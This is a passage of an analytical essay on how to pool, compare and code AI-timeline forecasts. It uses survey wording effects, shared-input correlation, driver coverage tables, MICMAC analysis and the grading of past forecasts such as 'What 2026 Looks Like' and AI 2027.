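An alternative is to give more weight to the forecasts that seem better. In its 2023 review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI published combined results weighted by how convincing its staff found each forecast. There is a reasonable case for this, since equal weighting is also a choice, and it treats a detailed model and an offhand guess as equally informative.

The choice of weights can greatly change the combined forecast. Suppose one forecast gives a 60% chance of advanced AI by 2050 and another gives 15%. Putting 80% of the weight on the first gives a combined forecast of 51%, while putting 80% on the second gives 24%. People who already expect AI soon will probably find the first forecast more convincing, so their combined figure will partly reflect their own opinion, even if they present it as a summary of the literature.

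A record of accuracy would be a better basis for unequal weights, but nobody has one for AGI. A record on short-term questions about AI may help, though skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to events decades away. An analyst who sets weights by judgement should also publish the equal-weighted result and show how much the weights would have to change to alter the conclusion.

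### Shared inputs

Ten forecasts that rely on the same data contain less information than ten independent ones. If all are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, r, then n forecasts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Ninety more forecasts of the same kind would raise it only to 1.98, and no number of them could bring it above 2.

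The formula follows from the variance of an average. Averaging independent forecasts lets their errors cancel, so the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of forecasts. Averaging can't remove the part of the error that correlated forecasts share.

An analyst can't measure r directly until the forecasts resolve, but a coder can record where each forecaster got the main inputs. In Cunningham's list of growth forecasts, for example, several institutions borrowed Acemoglu's figures or framework. AI timelines similarly depend on METR's time horizon. Sarma and colleagues extrapolate it, the AI Futures Project uses it in its model, and LEAP's panellists have answered a question about it. An error in METR's measurements could therefore affect all three.

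To avoid overweighting a shared input, an analyst can average the forecasts that use it before combining them with the rest. If seven out of ten forecasts use the same figure, a plain mean gives that figure 70% of the weight. Treating the seven as a single forecast reduces its weight to 25%. That may be too low if the seven forecasters also did independent work, so the analyst should report both results.

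Dependence between forecasts also weakens an argument about AGI timelines. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and write that this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. The methods are different, but the people using them saw the same AI systems released and often read each other's forecasts. Their agreement is still evidence, but probably much weaker evidence than separate confirmations would be.

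### How definition and wording change the answer

Forecasts that sound alike can be too different to combine. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median was 2047 for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that can do every *occupation*.

The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Respondents to both questions were asked to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

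The task and occupation questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first answered questions about several particular jobs, which may have made them think of obstacles. These differences might explain part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked half the respondents in which year the chance would reach a given level, and the other half what the chance would be by a given year. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, each respondent got the same form throughout. The table gives the median answers that Adamczewski reports.

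| What machines could do | Time until a 50% chance | Chance within a given time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

For every task, changing only the form of the question moved the 50% point from 20 years away to 40. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing usually shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years. The published 2047 forecast pools answers to both forms, so a coder should not compare it directly with a forecast from a survey that used only one.

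Adamczewski would also pool the task and occupation answers, because he considers them two wordings of the same question. The next table compares his result with that of the earlier method. He recalculates the 50% point for the occupation answers as 2110, rather than the published 2116.

| Answers pooled | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, by the mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
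| Every occupation, by the mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both with equal weight, by the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 comes from the mean, which stays low for centuries because a minority of respondents gave occupations little chance even at distant dates. The median is not affected by how extreme that minority's answers are.

Adamczewski argues for a single result partly because of how people use the survey. He looked at 20 articles that cite it and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks (2047), one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. Combining the questions prevents this kind of selection, but the combined date, 2073, averages two answers that can't logically be reconciled. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject unstable, in which case there is no settled belief for the combined date to measure.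 For a coverage table, it is better to keep separate entries for tasks and occupations and let an analyst combine them openly.

The gap persisted in a further AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026 and summarised in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. The 50% date was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, 56 years apart, and the researchers say it is unclear why the difference is so large. They analysed answers from 1,580 people, collected in December 2024. They caution that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find people to invite.

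### Forecasts from 2026

The table below lists forecasts that someone writing about AI timelines in 2026 might have collected. Each date is a median, meaning the forecaster or group gives a 50% chance that the target will be reached by then.

| Forecasters | Target | Condition | When they answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | December 2024 | 2042 |
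| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None | December 2024 | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | More than half of panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| LEAP experts | AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | None | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| Metaculus | AGI, by tests a judge can check | None reported | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
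| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI for software engineering | None | Early 2026 | Mid-2028 |

The average of the six medians is about 2047, or about 2037 without the occupation row. Neither figure is a forecast, because no event corresponds to the average of these targets. The ten-year change from dropping one row also shows how much the result depends on what the collector happened to include.

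The dates of the answers also matter. A news report in September 2026 could present 2042 as the latest view of AI researchers, even though the researchers gave that answer 21 months earlier. Even within one survey, people may answer with different information. LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark used in the 8-hour question. The Forecasting Research Institute had given panellists a starting value from before that update.

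Kokotajlo's row may already be out of date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November AI Futures Project update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, is a different target from automating software engineering, so a coder should give the 2027 forecast a new row instead of changing mid-2028 to 2027.

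The same group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has also caused confusion. The group described 2027 as their most likely year for AGI, and later added a note that their medians had been somewhat later. A forecaster who thinks AGI might take decades gives some probability to much later dates, which makes the median later without changing the most likely year. Recording 2027 as a median would make the group look more confident about an early arrival than it was.

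### Deciding what to combine

An analyst can decide how to treat a set of forecasts by comparing their targets first, then their conditions, dates and inputs. The decision should not depend on whether the numbers agree, because they may match when the forecasts are of different events and may differ widely between good forecasts of the same event.

**Analysts can pool forecasts that have the same target, test and conditions and were made at about the same time.** Forecasts for LEAP's question about the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 meet these criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 92 gigawatts for experts, 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public. The average is 87 gigawatts if the groups have equal weight and about 85 if they are weighted by their size in the panel's first three surveys, so the choice of weighting makes little difference.

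The choice of weights matters more for the 8-hour software question. The medians were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Weighting the groups equally gives about 2032, while weighting them by size gives about 2035 because the public is by far the largest group. All three groups forecast the same thing, so their answers can be pooled, but the analyst has to decide whose opinion the figure should represent. Averaging group medians only approximates a proper pool, which would require the individual answers.

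Forecasts are best converted to a common target if the forecasters have published the numbers this requires. For example, an analyst can convert LEAP's conditional date of 2050 to an unconditional date of about 2057 and compare it with an unconditional forecast of the same event.

A summary can easily omit the condition attached to a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI progress could soon fit six years' worth of advances into two. The median forecast was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. These two medians are easy to pool, and their mean (14%) and geometric mean of odds (13%) nearly agree. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The 18% can't go into the same pool without the forecasters' probability for those scenarios and their estimate if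 the scenarios don't occur.

Sometimes one forecast can't be converted into another but does set a latest date for it. AI that can do every task can also complete 8-hour software tasks, so anyone who expects AI to do every task by 2042 should expect it to complete 8-hour software tasks by then or earlier. This limit holds only for consistent forecasters, and the answers about tasks and occupations show that groups of respondents aren't always consistent.

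**If each source has kept its own definition but the definitions differ, an analyst can compare only direction or rank.** AI Impacts has used almost identical questions since 2016, so its move from 2047 to 2042 can be fairly compared across the two surveys, subject to changes in who responded. The Metaculus and Kokotajlo forecasts also moved earlier in the periods described at the start. An analyst can report that all three moved earlier without claiming that they agree on a year.

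Counting the directions in which forecasts moved has limits too. If each source were equally likely to move either way and none influenced another, all three would move earlier by chance one time in eight. Because the sources share information, the actual chance is higher. The count also doesn't measure how far each forecast moved, and it depends on the starting date the analyst chooses.

Ranks are useful when several groups answer the same set of questions. An analyst could check whether superforecasters expect faster progress than experts on most of the questions, even if the answers to one are in gigawatts and the answers to another are in years.

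**In all other cases, the analyst reports the forecasts side by side.** Metaculus's 2033 and Kokotajlo's 2028 forecasts are an example. Nobody has published a probability connecting their two targets, so an analyst would have to invent one to convert either forecast into the other. The final result is therefore a table with each forecast's target, condition and date.

Medical reviewers face the same situation when studies differ too much for meta-analysis. Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) wrote a reporting guideline for them, *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*. It has nine items and covers reviews of interventions, but most of it transfers to forecasts with little change:

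- Explain how you grouped the studies. For forecasts, this means listing the targets and the rule for treating two of them as the same.
- State the common measure and any conversions, such as the change from LEAP's 2050 to 2057.
- Describe the method of synthesis and justify it, including the choice between mean and median.
- Say which results you gave priority and why.
- Describe how you examined heterogeneity, for instance by comparing forecasts with different question forms.
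- Assess how certain the findings are, taking shared inputs into account.
- Describe the tables and charts, and the order in which they present the studies.
- Report the results for each group, with the forecasts that contributed to them.
- State the limitations of the synthesis.

The guideline's item on priority would most affect how people report AI timelines. A writer who leads with 2042 and omits 2098 has given only one of two answers from the same survey, and would have to explain that choice under the guideline.

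## Finding variables that forecasts leave out

Each row of a coverage table shows what one forecaster considered, and each column shows how many forecasters considered one driver. A nearly empty column may mark a driver that the forecasters as a group have neglected. They may also have had a good reason to leave it out, so an analyst has to judge whether the gap matters.

### Four kinds of omission

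- *Nobody names the driver.* Every cell in its column says "absent".
- *Forecasters name it but hold it fixed.* The column is full, so the driver looks well covered, but no forecast shows what would happen if it changed. Sarma and colleagues, for example, largely assume that current investment and scaling will persist.
- *Forecasters treat it as an outcome but never as a cause.* Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that a leading training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Electricity here results from growth in compute. How far a shortage of electricity would slow that growth is a different question, which Epoch AI takes up in a separate analysis. A coder who collected only forecasts of demand would need a field for each variable's role to notice that the question was missing.
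- *Two drivers never interact.* AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) varies both the supply of compute and the automation of AI research. It leaves out AI's effect on designing and producing chips, so automation in the model cannot increase the supply of compute.

An ordinary coverage table doesn't show when forecasts leave out an interaction between two drivers, because both drivers have full columns. The omission can still change the forecast. Suppose a chip shortage alone would delay AGI by two years and a legal limit on training alone would delay it by one. Together they might delay it by three years, or by only two if the law forbids only training runs that companies lacked the chips for anyway. To look for such gaps, a coder needs a second table with a row for each pair of drivers, which means 15 rows for six drivers.

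### Four forecasts and six drivers

The table below is one reader's coding, without a second coder, of four forecasts from 2025 and 2026:

- AI Futures Project's simulation model, coded from the main text of its December 2025 post.
- Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, a trend extrapolation that Owen (2025) introduced in *What will AI look like in 2030?*
- The first three LEAP surveys, coded from the questions and the published findings on rationales.
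- The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, coded from its summary and first three chapters, which contain its forecasts.

A variable is coded "outcome" if the forecasters predict the variable itself. A driver is coded "held fixed" if they name it only as something that could break the trend they assume. Epoch AI and LEAP were coded from summaries and reported findings, which can show that a driver is present but not that it is missing, so they are marked "not coded" where the others could be marked "absent".

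| Forecast | Training compute | AI automation of research | Electricity | Adoption | Government action | Developers' own pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Varied with numbers | Varied with numbers | Mentioned | Varied | Absent | Absent |
| Epoch AI | Held fixed | Held fixed | Outcome; held fixed as a cause | Outcome | Held fixed | Not coded |
| LEAP | Held fixed | Outcome; held fixed as a cause | Outcome; held fixed as a cause | Outcome | Held fixed | Not coded |
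| Sarma and colleagues | Held fixed | Varied | Mentioned | Varied | Held fixed | Absent |

The codes rest on the following passages.

AI Futures Project reports how many years its forecast moved when it changed its assumptions about training compute. Owen's forecast applies "if scaling persists to 2030", and Sarma and colleagues make a similar assumption. LEAP panellists held their assumptions about compute fixed, but those assumptions differed. Panellists who expected rapid progress often assumed that computing power would keep growing, while those who expected slow progress cited its cost.

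*AI automation of research.* AI Futures Project also gives the effect of this driver in years. Epoch AI lists it as one reason trends might break. In LEAP's rapid scenario, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), AI shrinks years of research "into days and weeks", so faster research is part of the outcome. Many panellists also expected AI to speed up its own development. Sarma and colleagues would revise long timelines if AI automated more than half of AI research.

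*Electricity.* AI Futures Project lists energy among the limits that could slow growth but gives it no separate value. Epoch AI forecasts a need for gigawatts of power and assumes supply can keep up. LEAP's median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, and some panellists gave energy as a reason for slow progress. Sarma and colleagues mention energy in a footnote about defining AGI by its inputs.

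*Adoption.* AI Futures Project doesn't model automation of the wider economy, but Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, thinks including it would make a takeoff within three years more likely. Owen notes that AI's effects on society may lag far behind its capabilities. LEAP's panellists forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. Sarma and colleagues contrast the slow electrification of factories with ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months.

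AI Futures Project's post has no passage on government action. Epoch AI lists tighter regulation among the reasons for a break in trend, and Sarma and colleagues list regulatory intervention among the possible causes of an AI winter. LEAP panellists assumed slow drug approval when they forecast sales of AI-discovered drugs.

*Developers' own pauses.* AI Futures Project's post doesn't mention developers choosing to pause either. Sarma and colleagues describe company frameworks that require extra safety measures once an AI system has dangerous capabilities, but they don't describe a company that stops training. Another coder could reasonably count those frameworks and enter "mentioned".

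None of the four forecasts varies government action, although three mention it. All four mention electricity, but none gives the effect of a shortage. No forecast mentions pauses by developers. These three variables may be neglected, but a second person should code them before anyone relies on this finding, since coders tend to agree least about rarely mentioned drivers.

### Why the comparison list must come from outside

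The table has a column for developers' pauses, although none of the four forecasts uses them as a driver. A coder who created columns only for the drivers in the forecasts would have made five, and the table would still have looked complete.

Reading more forecasts reveals a missing driver only if one of them mentions it. Researchers who code texts often stop at *saturation*, the point at which further texts add no new codes. Suppose the first ten forecasts produce 30 codes, the next ten add 6, the next ten add 1, and the last ten add none. The coder can reasonably stop reading forecasts of this kind, but the result only shows that these forty forecasts mention 37 drivers, and their writers may all have read the same papers. A text by an electricity grid operator might add five more codes.

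Saturation also depends on how finely the coder splits the drivers. A coder who uses a single code for "energy" will add no more energy codes after the first text that mentions power, but one who uses separate codes for grid connections, gas turbines and planning permission could keep adding them for much longer.

One source of an outside list is horizon scanning, in which experts search systematically for threats and opportunities that few people have recognised yet. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) found only one study that checked such a scan afterwards. Of the 15 issues the scan identified in 2009, five had become much more important by 2019. Many of the columns a coder takes from a scan will therefore probably turn out not to matter, but including them does little harm. These figures don't measure how many important issues the scan missed.

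Histories of other technologies suggest drivers that people in the AI field might overlook. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. This supports adding a column for the time organisations need to change how they work. Sarma and colleagues warn that software can spread far faster than electric motors did, so the history is more useful for choosing what to code than for estimating how long the delay will be.

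Risk catalogues have a different bias because their authors look for harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, covers security attacks on AI systems and competition between developers. A coder has to ask whether each harm could also change the pace of AI. The theft of a model might do so if it led companies to restrict their own researchers' access.

Coders can also add columns in response to events. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model would be a reason to add a column for developers' restraint, even if no forecaster had discussed it. However, this method can only identify a variable after a relevant event has happened.

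People from other fields may notice missing variables sooner. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex-systems researchers. They also point out that science fiction writers explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed.

### Neglect or reasonable omission

A forecaster can reasonably leave out a driver that could hardly change the answer, or one that acts only after the target has been reached. For example, wide adoption of AI matters a great deal for economic growth but much less for when AI Futures Project's Automated Coder arrives, since it could exist inside a single company. Forecasters may also cover a driver under another name. One who allows for slow growth in compute has already accounted for some electricity shortages.

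A sensitivity test is the simplest way to find out how much a driver matters. An analyst changes one input, keeps the others fixed, and sees how far the forecast moves. Kokotajlo did this with METR's time horizon, which grows faster than exponentially in his preferred version of the model. Assuming exponential growth instead delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030. A forecast that holds the shape of this trend fixed therefore leaves out several years of uncertainty.

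Changing a model's inputs can't test a driver that the model doesn't contain. Someone has to add the driver and run the model again, as AI Futures Project did when it replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. With median settings, the forecast date for a "superhuman coder", a milestone close to the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group divides the five years roughly as follows.

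| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for various inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

The old model treated researchers' labour as the only input to better software. Leaving out compute for experiments made its forecast about a year too early, judged by the new model, and no test of the old model's inputs could have revealed this. Its designers had also assumed, without noticing, that improvements in software do not get harder to find. Correcting that assumption accounts for part of the two-year delay. The group says that improving the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

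A rough calculation can sometimes stand in for a new model. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year. Suppose a shortage of electricity cut that growth from fourfold to twofold for three years:

growth without the shortage = 4³ = 64-fold

growth with the shortage = 2³ = 8-fold

Compute would end up at an eighth of its expected level, and making up the difference at fourfold annual growth would take a year and a half (4^1.5 = 8). If progress depended only on compute, the forecast date would be about a year and a half later. Leaving this out is a serious omission for someone who is confident of AGI in the early 2030s. It matters far less for LEAP's median forecast, in which the 25th and 75th percentiles are 26 years apart.

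Some forecasts only extend a pattern, so they have no inputs to change. For these, an analyst can use Armstrong and Sotala's counterfactual resiliency check, which tests whether the pattern would have held if history had gone differently. If not, the forecaster is relying on an unstated assumption.

Armstrong and Sotala's example is Robin Hanson's prediction of another technological revolution, based on the timing of earlier ones. Suppose a historian believes that the industrial revolution needed Protestantism and that Protestantism was a fluke, the work of Martin Luther. Hanson's model leaves out religion and treats the timing of revolutions as regular. Anyone who accepts the model must believe either that Protestantism was bound to arise or that the industrial revolution did not need it. The check exposes this assumption, which a coder can add to the table. It doesn't settle who is right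 about history, and Armstrong and Sotala say that it shouldn't be used to dismiss models. They judged that Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible ideas about how technology and society develop.

The same check works on METR's trend, which has been steeper since 2024. Kokotajlo's preferred explanation is that AI companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. If they had not, the trend would probably have stayed closer to its earlier pace. A forecaster who extends the steeper line therefore assumes that reinforcement learning can keep growing as fast as it has. Kokotajlo doubts this, because its growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute for training. "Room to scale up reinforcement learning" deserves a column, even if nobody who extends the line mentions it.

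Nobody can rerun history, so if analysts disagree about what would have happened without reinforcement learning, the check cannot resolve their disagreement.

### Tracing indirect influence

A driver can affect the target indirectly. For example, public anger about AI may lead to a law that removes chips from a data centre. *Structural analysis* is a method for finding such indirect effects. Its best-known version, MICMAC, grew out of a 1974 study of nuclear energy in France. Arcade, Godet and colleagues describe how it works in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*.

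A group of experts lists the variables in a system, normally no more than 80, and agrees on what each one means. The group then scores how strongly each variable directly affects each of the others, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a strong one. Seventy variables require nearly 5,000 judgements. In practice, about a fifth of the scores are above 0.

A small case needs only three variables. Each row shows a variable's direct effect on the others.

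| Effect of | On public reaction | On regulation | On compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reaction | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Regulation | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Compute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Public reaction has no direct effect on compute. To find its indirect effect, the analyst squares the matrix, which means multiplying it by itself. The new entry for public reaction and compute adds up the products along every two-step route, through public reaction itself, through regulation and through compute:

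(0 × 0) + (3 × 3) + (0 × 0) = 9

The 9 comes entirely from the route through regulation. Cubing the matrix would find three-step routes, and higher powers would find longer ones. Arcade and colleagues report that the ranking of variables usually stops changing once routes of four or five steps are included.

The analyst adds up each row to rank the variables by influence, first with the direct scores and then with the indirect ones. Arcade and colleagues call a variable "hidden" if it ranks higher in the second ranking than in the first. In a 65-variable study of an African country, civil society's degree of expression rose from 13th to 5th, and the influence of the Western model of development rose from 25th to 12th.

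Comparing this ranking with a coverage table helps separate neglected variables from those that forecasts reasonably omit. If a variable has a lot of influence but its column is nearly empty, the forecasts have probably neglected it. A variable that has little effect on the others, and that they have little effect on, can usually be left out.

The main objection is that the scores are guesses, so their product is also a guess. If the group had given both links a 2, the indirect effect would be 4 instead of 9. A score of 9 also doesn't mean an effect is three times as strong as one with a direct score of 3, because the scale only ranks effects. The scores also omit direction and timing. Regulation could restrict compute or subsidise it, and either could take a month or ten years.

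What the group itself overlooks is a bigger problem for this purpose. Arcade and colleagues acknowledge that the dominant expertise in a group can strongly bias the results and that a consensus can be wrong. If a group of AI forecasters gives public reaction a 0 for its effect on regulation, the matrix will show no indirect effect on compute through regulation, however many times the analyst multiplies it. Arcade and colleagues also say that about 80% of results confirm what the group already thought. They treat this as partly validating the method, but it is weak validation because the group supplied the scores.

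Having two groups from different fields score the same variables separately would show which rankings depend on who does the scoring. The remaining results are best used as a list of questions to investigate. Arcade and colleagues see most of the method's value in the 20% of results that surprise the group.

### AI forecasts for the empty cells

After identifying a neglected driver, an analyst needs conditional forecasts to estimate its effect, such as the date of AGI if governments restrict large training runs and the date if they don't. Human panels have time for only a few such questions, but AI forecasting systems could answer thousands. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

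*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute. It reports that, as of November 2026, the best AI forecasting systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised ones.

The evidence on conditional questions is much weaker. The institute tested AI systems on these questions about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether the systems were better than an average smart person. The institute was preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.

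Even a perfect conditional forecast may not give the effect of a driver. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments are more likely to restrict training if progress is fast. The numbers below are invented.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments restrict training | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 with restrictions | 70% | 10% |
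| Chance of AGI by 2035 without restrictions | 80% | 20% |

Restrictions lower the chance of AGI by 10 points in both cases. But if governments do impose them, progress is probably fast (0.30 / 0.40 = 75%), and if they don't, it is probably slow (0.40 / 0.60 = 67%). The correct conditional forecasts are therefore

with restrictions: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%

without restrictions: 0.33 × 80% + 0.67 × 20% = 40%.

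An analyst who put these two figures in the table would conclude that restrictions bring AGI closer. To find the causal effect, the forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in the restrictions, so they need to ask separately about fast and slow progress. Ten yes-or-no variables produce too many combinations for a human panel, but an AI system could work through them at little extra cost. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he doesn't know of any study of how well it works.

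The institute is using a strategy game, Freeciv, to study the problem. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to observe the causal effect directly and compare it with an AI system's prediction. Forecasting the real world is harder, but the game may still show how much accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.

According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts dispute that this shows a real problem. The questions in a coverage table's empty cells are conditional, usually causal and always about AI, so AI systems' strong results in forecasting elections are weak evidence of how well they would answer these questions.

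AI systems are also a poor source for the list of drivers itself because they have probably learned from many of the same forecasts. The RAND team watched for blind spots that its language models might share.

A cautious analyst could still use AI forecasts to decide which empty cells to investigate first. If an AI system estimates that restrictions on training would change the predicted date by five years and a shortage of transformers would change it by two months, a human panel's time is better spent on restrictions. The AI's answers belong in a separate row, with the system's name and the date. The original forecaster's cell stays "absent", because the AI's estimate doesn't show what that person would have said.

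## Checking coded forecasts against later events

Some AI forecasts are now old enough to check, and their errors may reveal which drivers forecasters tend to neglect. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people who predicted AI's technical progress well did much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, and that these will increasingly decide how AI develops. If Nardo is right, the political columns of a coverage table deserve the most attention.

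### From a story to a list of claims

To test an old forecast, a grader starts from the text as first published and splits it into claims that could turn out true or false separately. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* made four claims in one sentence about the largest models of 2023. The models would have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant share of Nvidia's chips. If three of these claims came true, a grader who split the sentence would record three successes and a failure instead of one partial success.

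The grader then codes each claim by domain, such as technology or politics, and by precision. The essay also claims that hype about AI is building in 2022, but it sets no threshold, so many outcomes could fit. Claims with stated odds are easier to score. The forum post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If those odds are right, AI should manage about four tasks from the first list and one from the second. Nobody can score a story this way unless its writer says how likely each part is.

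The last step is to record the outcome. Besides "right", "partly right" and "wrong", the scheme needs codes for claims that are not yet testable and claims about things that nobody has measured. It also needs a code for "condition not met", because a conditional forecast is neither right nor wrong if its condition fails.

### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote his essay more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and it describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims from the first three years.

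| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The evaluation gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. Just over half of the claims were correct, which is impressive for a story about a fast-moving technology. The share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before.

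The grades are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on all 35 claims, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The choice of evidence could also make a large difference. Kokotajlo had predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The evaluator first compared this with a model that used 3.5 × 10²⁴, so the forecast looked 14 times too high. A reader then pointed out a larger model from the same year, at 3 × 10²⁵, which put the forecast within a factor of two.

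The evaluator also tried having o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025, do the work. It found 23 valid claims and six invalid ones, against the evaluator's 33, including two that the evaluator had missed. But it merged separate claims, invented dates and graded a prediction that it had itself dated to 2030. Its scores for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from the evaluator's by an average of 0.75. By the evaluator's own counts for 2022 and 2023, marking every claim "right" would have given a difference of only 0.47:

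(12 × 0 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 19 = 0.47

Newer models with web access would probably do better, but any automatic grader should have to beat this simple rule.

### Were the political claims worse?

The evaluator had the impression from skimming the claims that the technical ones were more accurate than those about society, but did not count them by domain. Nardo instead lists successes and failures, describing the successes as mostly technical and the failures as mostly political or cultural. The successes include the development of chatbots into agents and the size of the largest training run. The failures are a surge in AI propaganda, an internet split along ideological lines, AI censorship that sorts people into bubbles, and AI that shifts people's political views.

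Kokotajlo discussed most of these failures in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026). The interview also covers technical failures and a political success missing from Nardo's lists. The table sorts ten of the essay's claims by domain, with outcomes drawn from the interview, the evaluation and Nardo's post.

| Claim | Domain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
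| Chatbots develop into agents | Technology | Right |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Technology | Close |
| No substantially bigger models appear in 2024 | Technology | Disputed |
| Agents come from training language models on games | Technology | Wrong |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Industry | Wrong |
| By 2023, revenue can recoup training costs within about a year | Economy | Right |
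| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026 | Economy | Too low: billions |
| The United States and China fight over chip restrictions | Geopolitics | Right, but it began two years earlier than forecast |
| AI propaganda surges | Politics | Wrong, or unmeasured |
| The internet splits along ideological lines | Culture | Wrong |

Nardo's pattern still holds, but it is weaker than the lists suggest. The disputed claim also shows that graders can disagree about whether a prediction came true. The evaluation counts it among the essay's three most impressive predictions, but Collier lists it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models that year.

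"Unmeasured" may be the fairer code for the propaganda forecast. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong, but he told Collier that the effect could be negligible or as large as he predicted, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. His explanation for the failed split is more useful for finding neglected variables, because it identifies a driver he had held fixed, the politics of technology companies. In 2021, many of these companies seemed to lean left in deciding what users could post, and he assumed that this would continue and provoke a backlash. Several later became neutral or supported Donald Trump.

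### AI 2027 by kind of claim

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put more numbers into *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario. They graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), giving each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means events kept up with the scenario and 50% means they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%, but the pace varied greatly by kind of claim.

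| Kind of claim | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes with 80% success | A rising curve from the group's model | 104% of the predicted pace |
| Revenue of the leading company | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion a year |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
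| Growth in compute | Several figures | Mostly on pace |
| AI's acceleration of AI research ("uplift") | Rising through 2025 | 17% of the predicted pace |

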